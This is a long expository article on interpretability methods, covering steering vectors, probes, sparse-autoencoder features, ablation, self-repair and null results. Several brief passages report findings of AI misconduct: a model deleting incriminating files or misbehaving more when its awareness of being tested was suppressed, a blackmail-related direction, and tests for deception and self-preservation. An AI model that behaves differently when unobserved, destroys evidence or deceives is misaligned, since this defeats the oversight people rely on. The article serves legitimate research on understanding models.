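If a direction represents a concept, we should be able to predict how it will behave in cases that weren't used to find it. For example, the direction for a concept should stay similar when the question format changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) examines function vectors, which researchers extract from a model while it infers a task from examples in the prompt, and which can make the model perform the task without those examples. Vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. Both vectors drove the task, so the concept they shared could make up at most a small part of each. A second type of vector, built from attention heads chosen for responding to a concept consistently, was more stable across formats. These heads were mostly different from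 the ones that drove the task.

Researchers also need cases where the proposed concept and its likely substitutes predict different results. To separate what a model believes from what it is about to say, they could instruct it to give false answers to questions it can answer correctly. A direction for the coming answer should track the false answer, while a belief direction should still track the true one. Steering could test the same distinction, since pushing along a belief direction should change both the model's false answer and other conclusions that depend on the belief, such as the next step in a calculation.

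A probe's accuracy alone does not show that a model uses the directions the probe found. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) studied models that count the days between two dates. Their probe could decode the dates from Gemma 2 2B almost perfectly, but removing the directions it used lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Removing a four-dimensional subspace found by a form of DAS lowered it from 42% to zero. In another model, a probe decoded dates nearly as well before the model was trained. High probe accuracy may therefore reflect how much information survives in thousands of activation values, so a probe's score needs to be compared with the score of a probe on an untrained network.

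When steering seems to improve a model's reasoning, it should also be tested on problems the model already solves. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) introduces such a test, called Cross-Rule Transfer. Suppose a model wrongly rejects valid arguments of one form, and adding a vector makes it accept them. The researcher then adds the same vector while the model judges another form of argument, which it previously judged accurately. If the vector repaired the reasoning, those judgements should stay accurate. If the model now accepts every argument, the vector has only made it answer "valid". In the paper's experiments, steering often produced a blanket preference for one label.

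When researchers search for a direction by optimising its effect, they also need a baseline to judge a successful test. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites a result that any network can be made to fit any algorithm if there are no limits on how activations are matched to variables. DAS avoids this extreme by allowing only linear subspaces, but it can still find one that fits the data without being the model's mechanism. The researchers therefore ran the same swap with random subspaces and subtracted the resulting change from the effect of the subspace they had found.

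## Does the model use the direction when nobody is steering it?

A direction can represent a concept correctly, and steering with it can produce a behaviour, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce the behaviour. To find out whether a model uses a direction in ordinary runs, researchers usually ablate it and check whether the behaviour stops. Ablation is a better test of normal use than steering, but it also has problems.

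### How a push can take an unusual route

The simplest problem is that steering can move activations much further along a direction than ordinary text does. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation has a component above 3 along a direction d, and a researcher steers with a vector v of length 1 whose cosine with d is 0.1. If the component along v never exceeds 2 on ordinary text, it contributes at most 0.2 along d. Adding 30v contributes 3, which is enough to move a harmless prompt past the threshold. The model then refuses, although ordinary variation along v hardly affects its refusals.

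A push can also activate parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small network to show this. Each activation has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and feeds three neurons. Each neuron outputs the value below if it is positive, and zero otherwise:

- Neuron 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
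- Neuron 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Neuron 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers A if the outputs add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. It normally produces only four activations, two for each answer. The difference between the averages for A and B is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A example, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
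| Second A example, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B example, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B example, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B example plus v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B example plus v | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding v changes both B answers to A. In the first example, it does so entirely through neuron 3, which never fires on ordinary activations. In the second, it does so through neuron 1, which also produces one of the ordinary A answers. A researcher who looked only at the answers would not see this difference.

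Such a route can also cause unexpected answers later. In an extended version of the network, neuron 3 feeds a third answer, C. The push then makes the network answer C in some contexts where it normally would not, though it still gives the expected answer in others.

Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on real models: difference-of-means vectors, reconstructions by sparse autoencoders, and Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). All three moved activations measurably away from their ordinary distribution. The results can still be valid, because later layers may ignore the change.

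### Two useless parts that work together

An inactive route can open even when the push is no larger than normal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied swaps, which replace an activation's component along a direction with the component from another run. Their example is a network that turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and then computes

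output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output is therefore always x, and only the third number carries the input to it. They call the first number disconnected because it varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

Take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third number. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher replaces the component along v with the one from a run where the input was 5.

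1. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).
2. Their components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the swap adds (4/√2)v, which is (2, 2, 0).
3. The new activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network behaves as if its input had been 5 because v combines the variation in the disconnected number with the influence of the dormant number. This makes v misleadingly appear to carry the input. Checking the range of the component along v would not reveal the problem, because its value after the swap occurs naturally.

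Ablation would not reveal it either. Removing the component along v from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is −x + x = 0 for every input. The direction passes both tests, although it has no component along the third coordinate, which holds the number the network relies on.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences like one in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that records which name came first. In one MLP layer, swapping along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's last weight matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping all of the layer's neuron activations slightly increased the preference for the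 right name.

A direction from the residual stream did much better. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average. Removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore still left a reduction of 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything the model has computed at a token must pass through it. Most steering already happens there, which makes this problem less likely.

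### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called such results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that activations generally vary along some directions that the next step ignores, and that this is a fact about the network's geometry rather than an illusion.

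They also showed that the test for an illusion can reject a good explanation. In the three-number network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries the input. But part of it has no effect on the output, because raising the third number by 2 while lowering the second by 1 changes nothing. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

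By the same calculation, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect. If a researcher scales the remainders back to length 1 before the swap, both directions keep their full effect. So the test cannot pick out the suspicious direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues were also unconvinced by the evidence from GPT-2, because the swap in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find an effect. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect was large for a single component, since three components with effects that strong would together change the answer.

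The two sides mostly agree about what the swaps do but disagree about whether the MLP layer contains a real but hidden signal, such as two signals that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because they found equally effective directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This is a strong argument, because a search that succeeds with random weights cannot depend on anything the layer has learned.

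### Detecting, steering and ablating

In April 2026, an independent researcher compared three uses of the same direction: detecting a behaviour, steering against it and ablating the direction. The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy in what the researcher described as four model families, using directions from differences of means and from probes. In every case, subtracting more of the vector made the behaviour steadily rarer, but ablation was less reliable.

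| Model and behaviour | Ablating the difference of means | Ablating the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduced refusal | Reduced refusal |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Raised refusal by 3 percentage points | Reduced refusal |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduced sycophancy | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Did not reduce refusal | Failed in three of four versions of the model |

Neither kind of direction was consistently better. Anyone who had tried only detection and steering would have had no warning of the failures.

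The Mistral result needs more caution because the reported figures conflict. The researcher reported that every direction could detect its behaviour with an AUC of at least 0.91, but the summary of results lists an AUC of 0.49 for the Mistral difference of means, no better than chance. If the lower figure is right, this direction was a poor detector, not a good one that the model doesn't use. The summary also covers three model families, not four.

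### Why a difference of means can steer but fail when ablated

According to the researcher, a difference of means can combine a causal part, which the model uses, with a confound, which only accompanies the behaviour. For example, harmful prompts may also be more formal than harmless ones.

Suppose activations consist of two numbers, where the first drives refusal and the second tracks formality. Harmful prompts average (1, 0) and harmless ones (0, −3), so the difference of means is (1, 3). Adding this vector to an average harmless prompt gives (1, 0), and the model refuses. But ablating it from an average harmful prompt leaves (0.9, −0.3). The vector points mostly along the formality axis, so ablating it removes only a tenth of the number that drives refusal.

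The effect of ablation depends on where zero lies as well as on the size of the confound. If harmful prompts averaged (1, 3) and harmless ones (0, 0), the difference would be the same, but ablating it from an average harmful prompt would leave (0, 0) and stop the refusal.

The researcher proposes a remedy they call whitening, which finds the direction along which prompts vary most within each class, removes it from the activations and computes the difference of means again. This should remove formality, which probably varies a lot among harmful prompts. In the example, it sets the second number to zero and leaves (1, 0).

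For refusal in Gemma 2, the cleaned vector had a cosine similarity of 0.54 with the original. Ablating the cleaned vector lowered refusal by 17 percentage points, whereas ablating the original raised it by 3. For sycophancy in Llama 3, cleaning changed nothing. For refusal in Llama 3, cleaning made the vector slightly worse, perhaps because the removed direction contained something useful. Harmful prompts differ in how harmful they are, so the largest variation within a class is not necessarily a confound.

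The researcher turned this into a rule that keeps the original vector if its cosine with the cleaned one is at least 0.8 and otherwise uses the cleaned one. The chosen vector must then pass an ablation test. This procedure was right in all 22 cases, accepting 17 directions and rejecting 5. But the researcher chose the threshold after seeing the same data, in which no cosine fell between about 0.55 and 0.92, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the rule would work on another model or behaviour.

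### Removing features for single words

Sparse autoencoders allow ablation tests on a much larger scale. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants, since it is clear what each of these should affect. They removed the features one at a time from six models and measured how the word's logit changed. As a control, they removed other features with similar activation strengths from the same dictionary.

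The tests covered whole models layer by layer, some with more than one dictionary, which gave 208 combinations of layer and dictionary. In 178 of these, removing the single-word features lowered the words' logits significantly more than removing the controls did.

Cho and colleagues call this causal necessity, but most effects are far too small to eliminate a behaviour. Removing a feature for an ordinary noun lowered the noun's logit by an average of 0.063, which reduces its odds by about 6%. For numbers and digits, the average fall was 0.522, or about a 40% reduction in odds. Effects were also much larger in late layers than in early ones.

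The choice of dictionary mattered too. Cho and colleagues counted how often a word roughly kept its rank among the model's predictions at that layer, meaning its new rank was no worse than twice its old one. This happened for 96–98% of features with the LlamaScope dictionaries, and for 62–71% with GemmaScope on two Gemma 2 models. The models also differed, so either the model or the dictionary could explain this gap. But on a single model, Gemma 3 1B, the figure was 91% with GemmaScope and 68% with another dictionary.

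A model may still use a concept even if ablating a feature for it has little effect, because the dictionary may have spread the concept over several features, any of which can make up for the ablated one.

### Why a behaviour can survive ablation

Later layers can also write a direction back after a researcher has removed it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports an experiment with a direction for Chinese as opposed to English in a small Qwen model. Adding the direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Without intervention, the model's replies to Chinese prompts were 89% Chinese. Ablating the direction in early or middle layers barely changed this share, but ablating it at layer 24 cut it to 17.6%. The researchers did not conclude that the direction was strictly necessary, because the model may fall back on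 English when its activations are disturbed this way.

One way to test this is to remove the direction and see whether the behaviour becomes less common. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction, found at layer 40 of an 80-layer model, for a kind of response the researchers call derailing. When they removed it at all 80 layers, the number of derailed responses fell from 21 in 50 to 9 in one experiment and from 23 to 5 in another. Since the changes all went one way, the probability of necessity was about 0.57 in the first experiment and 0.78 in the second. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but left the behaviour in place, so general disruption doesn't explain the fall.

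A model may also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms in different contexts. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of refusal in a Qwen and a Llama model. A single direction was enough to cause or stop refusal when the models refused harmful requests because of safety training. But when the models were instructed to refuse everything, removing even five directions did not reliably stop them, and removing three or more began to make the Qwen model's text incoherent. Tests on harmful requests alone therefore can't show that a direction is necessary for refusal in general.

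Other parts of the network can also compensate when a component is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this self-repair in several model families when they ablated single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

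Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms. The first is normalisation. Rescaling an activation of (3, 4) to length 1 makes the second number 0.8, but if a researcher removes the 3 first, the second number becomes 1, without any other part of the model responding. The second mechanism involves neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when that output is removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair is of this second kind. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score for the right answer and another responds by subtracting 2, for a total of 8. Ablating the first neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by 8 instead of 10. The second neuron's contribution has risen from −2 to 0, which looks like repair even though no backup has switched on.

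To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how 81 later units responded. Of these units, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on only after a loss should have stayed flat and then jumped. Of the 68, 52 opposed the signal even in the unaltered model.

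This is good evidence against emergency backups among those units, but it comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer. Whether or not there is a backup, a behaviour that survives ablation may still have relied on the direction in ordinary runs.

### When removal is itself a push

Ahmad and colleagues also explain why setting a component to zero may not remove its information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. The neutral value is then 4, halfway between them, not 0. Ahmad and colleagues measure every intervention on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the value for the opposite answer.

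| New value | Position on the scale for a true statement | Position for a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −4 | +4 |

Setting this neuron to zero pushes it far beyond its normal value for "false". On a true statement, the model may then answer wrongly because of that push rather than because information is missing. On a false statement, the same ablation could strengthen the right answer. A researcher who averaged over both kinds of statement might see almost no effect.

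Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced set of statements usually puts it near the midpoint between a pair's two values. But pairs differ, and when the two values are close together, even a small error is a large push relative to the gap between them. Replacing the activation with its value from a randomly chosen statement gives a different push each time. Ahmad and colleagues avoid these problems by calculating the midpoint separately for each matched pair.

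The problem is smaller for features in a sparse autoencoder, because most of them are already zero on most tokens. But setting one to zero can still produce an unnatural combination of features. When a model processes the word "Paris", its Paris feature would not normally be off while the word's other features stay unchanged.

### What adding and ablating show together

Each test can succeed or fail, which gives four possible combinations.

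| Adding causes the behaviour? | Ablating stops it? | What this supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The direction can produce the behaviour, and the model probably uses it under these conditions | Different parts of a mixed vector pass each test, or the direction works through a dormant route |
| Yes | No | The direction is a way to control the behaviour, with no evidence that the model normally relies on it | The model uses it but has another route, or later layers write it back |
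| No | Yes | The behaviour depends on something along the direction | The direction supports many abilities, or setting it to zero caused damage |
| No | No | There is no evidence that the direction affects the behaviour | The layer, strength or direction was wrong |

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found belongs in the first row, which has the best evidence that a model normally uses a direction. That evidence isn't proof, because the suspicious direction in the three-number network belongs in the same row.

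The second row covers the failed ablations in the April comparison. Such failures are easy to overinterpret because the result can depend on which layers the researcher ablates. The language direction in Qwen would fall in this row if ablated only in early layers, but in the first row if ablated at layer 24.

A direction in the third row may be only a permissive cause, so researchers need to know what else the model lost when they removed it. Adding the direction might also fail because the behaviour needs something else that the new prompts lack.

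Even a clean ablation result applies only to the behaviour the researchers measured. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that ablating one French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's writing in French but left its understanding of French intact. The model needed the feature to produce French, but a researcher who tested only its writing could have wrongly concluded that it had lost the language altogether.

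## What does it show when steering fails or works only on some inputs?

Most steering results are averages over many prompts, and an average can hide prompts on which steering had no effect or the opposite effect. Suppose adding a vector raises the average probability of refusal from 45% to 55%. The vector may be a weak but reliable push towards refusal, raising the probability by 10 points on every prompt. Or it may be a strong push whose direction depends on the prompt, raising the probability from 0 to 100% on 55 of 100 prompts and lowering it from 100% to 0 on the other 45.

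An unchanged average can also hide steering's effects on individual inputs. If steering turns 20 of a model's 50 refusals into answers and 20 of its 50 answers into refusals, the refusal rate stays at 50%, but the probability of sufficiency is 0.4.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a forum post, describes a real case of this problem. An SAE feature seemed important for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. It mattered only in sentences that put the repeated name first, but its effect on those was large enough to raise the average for the whole set. The post recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. It also warns against trying one explanation of the variance after another, since some will fit by chance.

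### Prompts that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how steering affects individual prompts by applying contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. The question's steerability is the slope of the line fitted to these seven points. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

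Steerability varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half of the questions had negative slopes. A vector unrelated to the behaviour could produce this result, because it would still shift the logits slightly, up on roughly half of the questions and down on the rest. Slopes bunched around zero therefore suggest that the vector failed. But in some sets the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them negative, which suggests that the vector had a systematic but different effect on two kinds of question. Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the letter or word that stood for the behaviour in the answer options.

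Measuring logits also helps distinguish an uneven effect from an uneven starting point. If the logit difference starts at −1 on one question and −5 on another, a push that adds 2 to both changes the model's answer to the first question only. A researcher who recorded only the answers would conclude that steering works on only some inputs, although the push shifted the logit difference equally on both.

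The question sets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly also easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. So how well steering works depends more on the behaviour, or on the questions written about it, than on the model. Because both models answered the same questions, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the questions.

Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average. The vectors tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people usually want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

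### What predicts reliable steering?

Braun followed up on this work using 36 of the question sets and the same Llama model. Steering moved answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the set. Two properties of the activations used to make each vector predicted how reliable it would be.

One factor was how closely the training differences agreed with each other. The steering vector is their average, and vectors made from differences that agreed more closely had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way. For example, if the differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), and its cosine with each of them is 0.89. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and the cosine is 0.32, so the average leaves out most of what distinguishes the examples in either pair.

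The other predictor was how well the vector separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Braun measured each activation's position along the vector and calculated

d′ = (gap between the two averages) / (typical spread within each group)

where the spread is a standard deviation that combines both groups. Two invented behaviours show why the spread matters. The last column assumes bell-shaped distributions and gives the chance that a random example without the behaviour lies further along the vector than a random example with it.

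| Behaviour | Gap | Spread | d′ | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 1 | 24% |

Vectors with a higher d′ steered more reliably. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

The predictors seem more useful for anticipating when steering will fail than for improving it. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding instructions or worked examples made the training differences agree much more closely, but no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others. A likely reason is that instructions for and against a behaviour add much the same difference to every pair, whether or not that difference drives the behaviour. Vectors from different kinds of prompt pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they tended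 to fail on the same behaviours. Better training prompts alone are therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

Braun also found that trained classifiers could completely separate the two groups of activations even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours cleanly and that the difference of means misses the right direction. Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some boundary will separate almost any two groups that small, even with random labels.

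Another study, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), found no link between separation and success. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including writing in capital letters, sycophancy and impersonating Marie Curie. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour. The correlation between separation and the average score was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero.

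The two studies may be compatible, because they measured different things. Bas and Novak used the raw gap between positive and negative examples, without dividing it by the spread. By that measure, behaviour B in the table looks three times as well separated as behaviour A, although its two groups overlap far more. They also describe the gap in terms of activations in one place and scores for the behaviour in another.

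Bas and Novak also measured success differently from Braun, using the score that the steered model reached rather than how far steering moved each answer. A model that already shows a trait can reach a high score with a useless vector. If the gap is between average activations, it is also the length of the steering vector, so the same coefficient steers a behaviour with a larger gap more strongly. In Bas and Novak's experiments, scores rose and then fell as the coefficient grew, so a longer vector could pass the peak at a smaller coefficient. Calculating d′ and the change from the unsteered score for the same 50 behaviours would test these explanations. So far, the evidence for d′ comes from multiple-choice questions and one old model.

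The kind of behaviour mattered more in Bas and Novak's study of 50 behaviours. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change the manner of an answer but cannot supply facts, such as details of Curie's life. That is plausible, but they steered at only one layer, and steering also cut the average coherence score from about 88 to 49. Some impersonations may have scored poorly just because the text was incoherent.

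### Features that detect a concept but do not produce it

An SAE feature may detect the concept it is named after without causing the model to express it. Similarly, the direction that revealed blackmail in Gemma 3 12B was hard to steer with.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. They start with the logit lens, a method that converts a direction straight into logits as if it came from the model's last layer, and list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list and calculate

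(1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is the increase in this value over the unsteered model. It is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to write one of the listed words.

In Gemma 2, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One early feature had an input score of 0.82 for variants of "primary" and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". So the feature affected the output by changing what the model treated as its input. A later feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy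 hair.

Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores, and features in the last third tended to have high output scores. Those in between scored low on both, but they may still be able to steer the model, because the output score measures only whether a feature promotes its own 20 tokens. It would not detect a change in behaviour such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleting incriminating files when Anthropic suppressed a feature related to testing.

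Dropping features with low output scores improved steering on the AxBench benchmark. In Gemma 2 9B, the average score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, which is 1.9 and 1.2 times the score with unfiltered features. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their results with the lower SAE scores that AxBench had published. Computing the output score is itself a small steering experiment. It takes little compute and helps find features that will work, but it does not explain why the others fail.

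Researchers at Anthropic have tried to explain why steering works with some features and not others by examining each feature's connections to later features. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features that respond to the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. Both are active when a model reads a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one, feature B, changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other, feature A, had no effect.

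Feature B leads to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green", while feature A leads to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. This suggested that feature A should matter when the model is asked for the hex value of green. When the researchers tried that prompt, suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The earlier null result was correct for the question about grass, but a researcher who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that feature A has no effect on what the model writes about green.

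The researchers then tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that worked. The score was the right feature's rank, scaled from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5. When Claude was given only the texts that activate each feature, the average was 0.457, barely better than guessing. When it was also given the tokens each feature promotes and the feature's connections to later features, the average improved to 0.355. In a group of five, that would move the right feature from an average rank of 2.8 to 2.4. Goel and colleagues present this as preliminary work, and ten groups is a small sample.

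Choosing an SAE whose features are easier to describe does not solve the problem either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models. They scored each SAE on steering and on interpretability, measured by how well a judge model could predict which texts activate its features. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

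Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over selection by output score, but the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero. The fall may be partly statistical, since comparing only strong features leaves less variation to predict. But a weak correlation is unsurprising, because the interpretability score measures only what activates a feature, not how the feature affects the output.

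### Coffee, coffins and tennis

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used public tools to try to reproduce Anthropic's results on feature steering. They used SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 features, and reproduced the basic results. Amplifying a coffee feature at layer 18 changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and suppressing it removed coffee from a text about a Swedish breakfast.

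Other features behaved less predictably. With a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and only a coefficient of 2 produced tennis. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at a coefficient of 5 but tea at 6 and 8. A feature labelled as being about pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and the model did not name a pigeon at any of the three strengths tested.

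In some cases steering seemed to fail because the feature was mislabelled. A feature at layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on any word containing "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". The feature consistently steered the model towards or away from that string of letters.

These examples show that such failures are easy to find, but not how common they are, because Ronge and colleagues selected them and report one short sample for each setting. They also sampled tokens partly at random. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but a small change in the logits can still change the output from one likely word to another. Almost any small change to the activations might therefore have caused the switch from baseball to football. Steering with random vectors of the same length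 would test this.

### Other reasons for a failed push

Steering can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer. Ronge and colleagues found that steering in early layers tended to make Llama's behaviour chaotic, while steering in late layers had little effect. Activation vectors usually grow longer through the network, so adding the same vector in a later layer makes a relatively smaller change. This may explain why the Llama result seems to conflict with the high output scores in Gemma's late layers. Arad and colleagues adjusted for this growth by scaling each added vector to the strongest feature active at that layer. Steering by multiplying a feature's activation also fails when the feature is inactive, because any multiple of zero is zero.

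Steering can also fail because it is too strong. *White-Box Interpretability* describes features for wrongdoing in Claude Mythos Preview that promoted a forbidden action at moderate strength but made the model refuse at high strength, apparently because the feature's negative meaning then had the stronger effect.

Steering can seem to fail because the model already shows the behaviour on almost every input. If it does so 97% of the time, even a perfect vector can add only 3 percentage points. A change in the logits can still show that steering had an effect.

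A model can recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary topics while steering them with unrelated SAE features. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while adding a feature for body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the steering was still on. The new answer included a stray reference to a law of optics.

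Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted its answer in 7.4% of steered responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. Recovery was most common when steering was just strong enough to pull the answer off topic, since stronger steering left the text too damaged to repair. Telling the model to return to the topic if it noticed it had drifted raised the share of responses with a successful restart to 14.8%.

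Much of this recovery seems to come from the model reading its own text. An unsteered model given an off-topic beginning corrected itself more often than the steered model did. But reading a relevant beginning explained only about half of the improvement after a restart, so something else also helps the model stay on topic. Setting 26 SAE features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the share of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%.

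A grader who scores only the final answer would count these recoveries as failures of steering, even though the vector clearly caused the off-topic beginning. At 3.8%, explicit recoveries can explain only a small share of null results, but this figure excludes recoveries that are not mentioned in the output.

The effect of steering can also depend on the version of the model. *White-Box Interpretability* lists as a limitation of the work on Mythos Preview that the effects of individual features can change during post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. The SAE studies used various early versions of the model, so a feature that did nothing in one might affect the released model, or the reverse. A similar difference had already appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing awareness of being tested caused more misconduct in an earlier snapshot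 than in the released model.

The same steering can also affect some behaviours and not others. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes steering an early version of the model against three vectors related to being tested or watched. The largest effect was on cooperation with human misuse. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Anthropic steered at roughly the greatest strength that left the text intact. As with Sonnet 4.5, the model may still have had some awareness of being tested, so the small effects do not rule out that this awareness influences deception.

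### What a null result rules out

If a vector produces a behaviour on none of 100 prompts, it probably works on fewer than 3% of similar prompts, because a vector that worked on 3% would fail on all 100 less than 5% of the time. With only 20 prompts, the same reasoning rules out success rates above about 14%. These limits apply only to the vector, layer, token positions, strengths and outcome that the researcher tested.

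When steering fails or works only on some inputs, another vector might represent the concept better, or the behaviour may need other causes that the prompts lack. The result therefore does not show that the model lacks the concept or never uses the feature.

A null result is more informative if another vector succeeds in the same set-up. Steering with feature A did not change the answer about grass, but suppressing feature B did, so the answer could be changed. We can therefore reasonably conclude that the model did not need feature A for that question. Only the question about hex codes showed that this conclusion does not extend to everything the model writes about green.

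## Does the measured outcome stand for the behaviour?

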